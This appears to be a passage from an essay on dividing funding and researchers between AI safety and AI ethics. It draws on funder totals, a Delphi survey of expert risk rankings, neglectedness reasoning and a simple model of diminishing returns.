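| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
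| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | About 32 | 138 |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so safety funding may have more than tripled in a year. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, some of which may have little to do with AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers AI's impact on young people, which is a present harm. But the table leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

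Even $1.85 billion is small compared with private investment in generative AI alone, which came to $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Manifund also lists about 140 full-time-equivalent staff who distribute the money. Neither that figure nor Silva's paper counts measure how many researchers work in either field.

A comparable total for ethics would have to include grants to civil rights groups and trade unions, and the salaries of lawyers and sociologists who spend part of their time on AI. Single grants are a poor substitute for that total. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute together came to about $1 million a year. One safety organisation obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*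 (2026). Three organisations are too few to infer the ratio of funding between the two fields.

### Which risks experts rank highest

Papers and grants show where research effort goes, but not where harm is most likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

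Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was within five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

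| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

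Experts rated false information, a familiar harm of today's chatbots, almost as severe as dangerous capabilities, so the severity ranking does not neatly separate near-term from long-term risks. The two differ more in their chance of catastrophe, which experts thought was much higher for dangerous capabilities. False information scored highly on average mainly because they expected it to do a lot of lesser damage.

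Near-term and long-term risks are again hard to separate when precautions are taken into account. Even with precautions, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons. This result is weaker than it looks, because only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others.

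The study also defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss is about a tenth of a percent of the world's annual economic output, but it counts as catastrophic just as human extinction does. The experts' 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk, and it can't be compared with Toby Ord's 10% for AI over a century. Because the study covered only the next five years, it also can't show how present harms compare with dangers expected in 2040.

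Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than skilled forecasters do. The ranking of the risks may be more reliable than the percentages, though the top five average scores differ by only 0.05 points.

Each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, and no more than 27% chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and concentration of power second. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this list but twentieth for severity, so the same experts ranked risks differently depending on the question.

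### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A funder needs to know more than how bad a problem is. Effective altruists often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem gets now, which matters because the same grant is a larger percentage increase for a smaller field.

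Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. If the field spends $50 million a year, another $1 million is a 2% increase, which solves 0.2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. If the field already spends $500 million a year, another $1 million does only 0.2 units of good, even though the problem is just as important and tractable.

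The Delphi study mainly provides evidence about how important each risk is. Its experts did not rate how tractable the risks were, and comparing the two scenarios is a poor substitute. Precautions lowered average severity by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, so the reductions do little to show which risks are more tractable. The chance of catastrophe fell most for the risks where it started highest, but those also had the most room to fall.

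Silva's counts give a rough idea of how neglected each topic is. Ten more papers would expand the literature on data work by 17%, and the literature on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk by 36%. They would expand the literature on interpretability by only 1.3% and on fairness by only 0.6%. On this measure, moving a researcher from a heavily studied topic to a neglected one in the same field could do more good than moving them between ethics and safety.

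But a topic may appear little studied for a good reason. Researchers may have tried it and made no progress, or they may publish the work somewhere the count does not cover. If contractors make data workers keep quiet, for example, a larger grant may achieve little unless it pays for something new, such as legal help for workers who want to talk.

Neglectedness can also change quickly. If safety funding has tripled, the next million dollars is a much smaller percentage increase than it would have been a year ago. Funding may also keep growing. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and models how much new money could reach the field over the next decade. Much of the $370 billion may go to other causes or stay unspent for years, but even 1% of it would be twice what Manifund expects safety funders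 to give in 2026.

### Dividing a hundred researchers

As a simple model of how these considerations lead to a division of effort, suppose a funder has 100 researchers to assign and thinks work on severe future risks is worth three times as much as work on present harms. Anyone who thinks the reverse can swap the two causes without changing the arithmetic.

If returns are constant, the hundredth researcher on a cause achieves as much as the first. Each researcher on future risks adds 3 units and each researcher on present harms adds 1. Assigning all 100 to future risks is worth 300 units, a split of 75 to 25 is worth 250 and an even split is worth 200. All the effort should then go to the better cause, even if it is only 1% better.

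But returns usually diminish, because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest and most useful projects. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 40 to 80. If a cause has weight *w* and *x* researchers, its value is *w* × ln(*x*), and one more researcher adds about *w*/*x*.

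With an even split, one more person on future risks adds 3/50, or 0.06, and one more on present harms adds 1/50, or 0.02. The funder should therefore move people towards future risks until the split reaches 75 to 25, where 3/75 and 1/25 are both 0.04. Under logarithmic returns, the best split always matches the ratio of the weights.

The best split depends as much on the shape of the curve as on the weights. If value grows with the square root of the number of researchers, returns diminish more slowly and the best split is 90 to 10. A very small field might even have increasing returns at first, since one person may achieve little until there are colleagues to check the work and data to share. Spreading researchers evenly over ten such fields could waste most of their effort.

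The logarithmic version of the model always assigns someone to every cause, however trivial, because the logarithm falls without limit as the number of researchers approaches zero. This result therefore doesn't show that every cause deserves a share. The case for some work on both present and future harms has to come from evidence that both are serious and that early projects on each are unusually productive.

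### What doubt about the weights does

The funder will not know that future risks deserve a weight of exactly 3. If the funder wants to do as much good as possible on average, the best split under logarithmic returns depends only on the average of the weights they think possible. In the next table, work on present harms always has a weight of 1.

| Possible weight of future risks | Average weight | Best split, future to present |
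|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 3 | 75 to 25 |
| 5 or 1, equally likely | 3 | 75 to 25 |
| 3 or 1, equally likely | 2 | 67 to 33 |
| 3 or one third, equally likely | 1.67 | 62.5 to 37.5 |
| 300 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | 30 | 97 to 3 |

Doubt doesn't automatically push the split towards the middle. A funder torn between weights of 5 and 1 should act like one who is sure of 3. The result in the fourth row favours future risks, even though the doubt looks symmetrical, with future risks either three times as valuable as present harms or a third as valuable. This is because the weight on present harms is fixed. If the weight on future risks were fixed and the doubt were about present harms, the same reasoning would favour present harms by 62.5 to 37.5. A funder who is unsure of both could instead make the two weights add up to the same total in each case, and would then split the researchers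 evenly.

In the last row, a 10% chance of an enormous weight determines almost the entire split, even though the funder thinks work on future risks is probably worthless. This is a milder form of Pascal's mugging. A funder who finds a 97-to-3 split absurd could limit how much any one uncertain estimate can influence the result, or set aside a share for present harms before doing the calculation. Both options are defensible, but they depart from expected value, and the funder should say so.

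These splits apply to the whole field, not to each funder. Suppose other funders already employ 90 researchers on future risks and 10 on present harms, and a new funder can hire 20 more. With weights of 3 to 1 in favour of future risks, the best split of all 120 researchers is 90 to 30, so all 20 should work on present harms, even though the new funder considers them less important. A funder that specialises therefore does not show that the field is badly divided, but the division goes wrong when every funder ignores what the others are doing.

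In Silva's 2025 count, 51% of papers were on safety and 49% on ethics. If research has logarithmic returns, this nearly even split would suit someone who gives the two fields equal weight, provided that paper counts measure effort. They do so only loosely, because an experiment on a large model may cost a hundred times as much as an analysis of a law. The count also doesn't measure what the research achieved.

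### People and money that cannot move

The model treats researchers as interchangeable, but a sociologist who is good at interviewing data workers may be of little use in testing whether an AI model can help build a pathogen. If 40 of the 100 researchers can work only on present harms, the funder can't reach 75 to 25 and should settle for 60 to 40. Moving technical researchers to work on present harms is also difficult. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) observes that past grants mostly went to technical safety work, and recommends helping technical researchers who have never studied human subjects to get through ethics review. Training takes time, so the division of effort is much harder to change in one year than over ten, as new students choose what to learn.

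Funding for one kind of work can also be hard to move to the other. In the short essay *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) argued that the two hardly competed for money, because funding for both was growing and donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk cared specifically about advanced AI and would have been unlikely to fund anything else. Krakovna also thought that the two attracted different people, and that too few had moved into advanced AI safety for other fields to have noticeably lost researchers.

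The part about money still fits the largest private funders. In its September 2026 call for new organisations, Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a project on data workers' wages could not win that money, however good it was. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, the money might well go to one of the dozen or so other causes it supports. The growth in funding also came mostly from long-standing funders. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

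The part about people is less convincing now. A field that published 1,282 conference papers in 2025 is large enough to affect what graduate students study. Many of its new authors may have come from general machine learning rather than ethics, but Krakovna's observation that the field was tiny is no longer enough to settle the question. Universities and government research councils can also move money between the two causes more easily than a private donor with a fixed purpose, so the 75 to 25 calculation is a practical question for them.

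### Who chooses the weights

The model takes the weights as given, but in safety philanthropy very few people choose them. More than half the money Manifund expects for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If he came to think that present harms deserved twice as much weight, how the whole field divides its effort could change, whatever researchers believed. The OpenAI Foundation, expected to be the second-largest funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products safety researchers examine.

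Leading developers also influence research priorities by publishing frameworks that set out which dangers would make them stop or add safeguards. Silva notes that most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Developers build tests for the dangers in their frameworks, so the frameworks affect what researchers can measure and publish.

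Silva mainly argues that the definition of safety leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community in its title or abstract, partly because Silva's definitions counted most research on bias as ethics. Silva therefore also looked at the papers' wording, and found that only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that toxicity filters worked badly for speakers of African American English, which is another case of a safety measure doing harm. A developer that gave racial harm no weight would have no reason to look for this problem.

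Arguments about how much weight to give each risk often mix up the question of how likely and severe the risk is with the political question of who benefits from talk about it and who decides which risks are listed. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other, since a warning about extinction could be both accurate and useful to the company that gives it. Some critics go further and reject scoring risks at all, because choosing the categories already favours some people's concerns.

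The experts in the Delphi study are well placed to estimate how likely a cyberattack is, and more evidence could prove them wrong. But knowing more about AI would not settle whether a million deaths should count the same as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts also judged AI's users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but the study did not survey these people as a group. A research council could leave the probabilities to specialists and ask a panel that includes data workers, patients and other members of the public to help choose the risk categories and their weights. The panel might still give future catastrophes the larger share of research effort.
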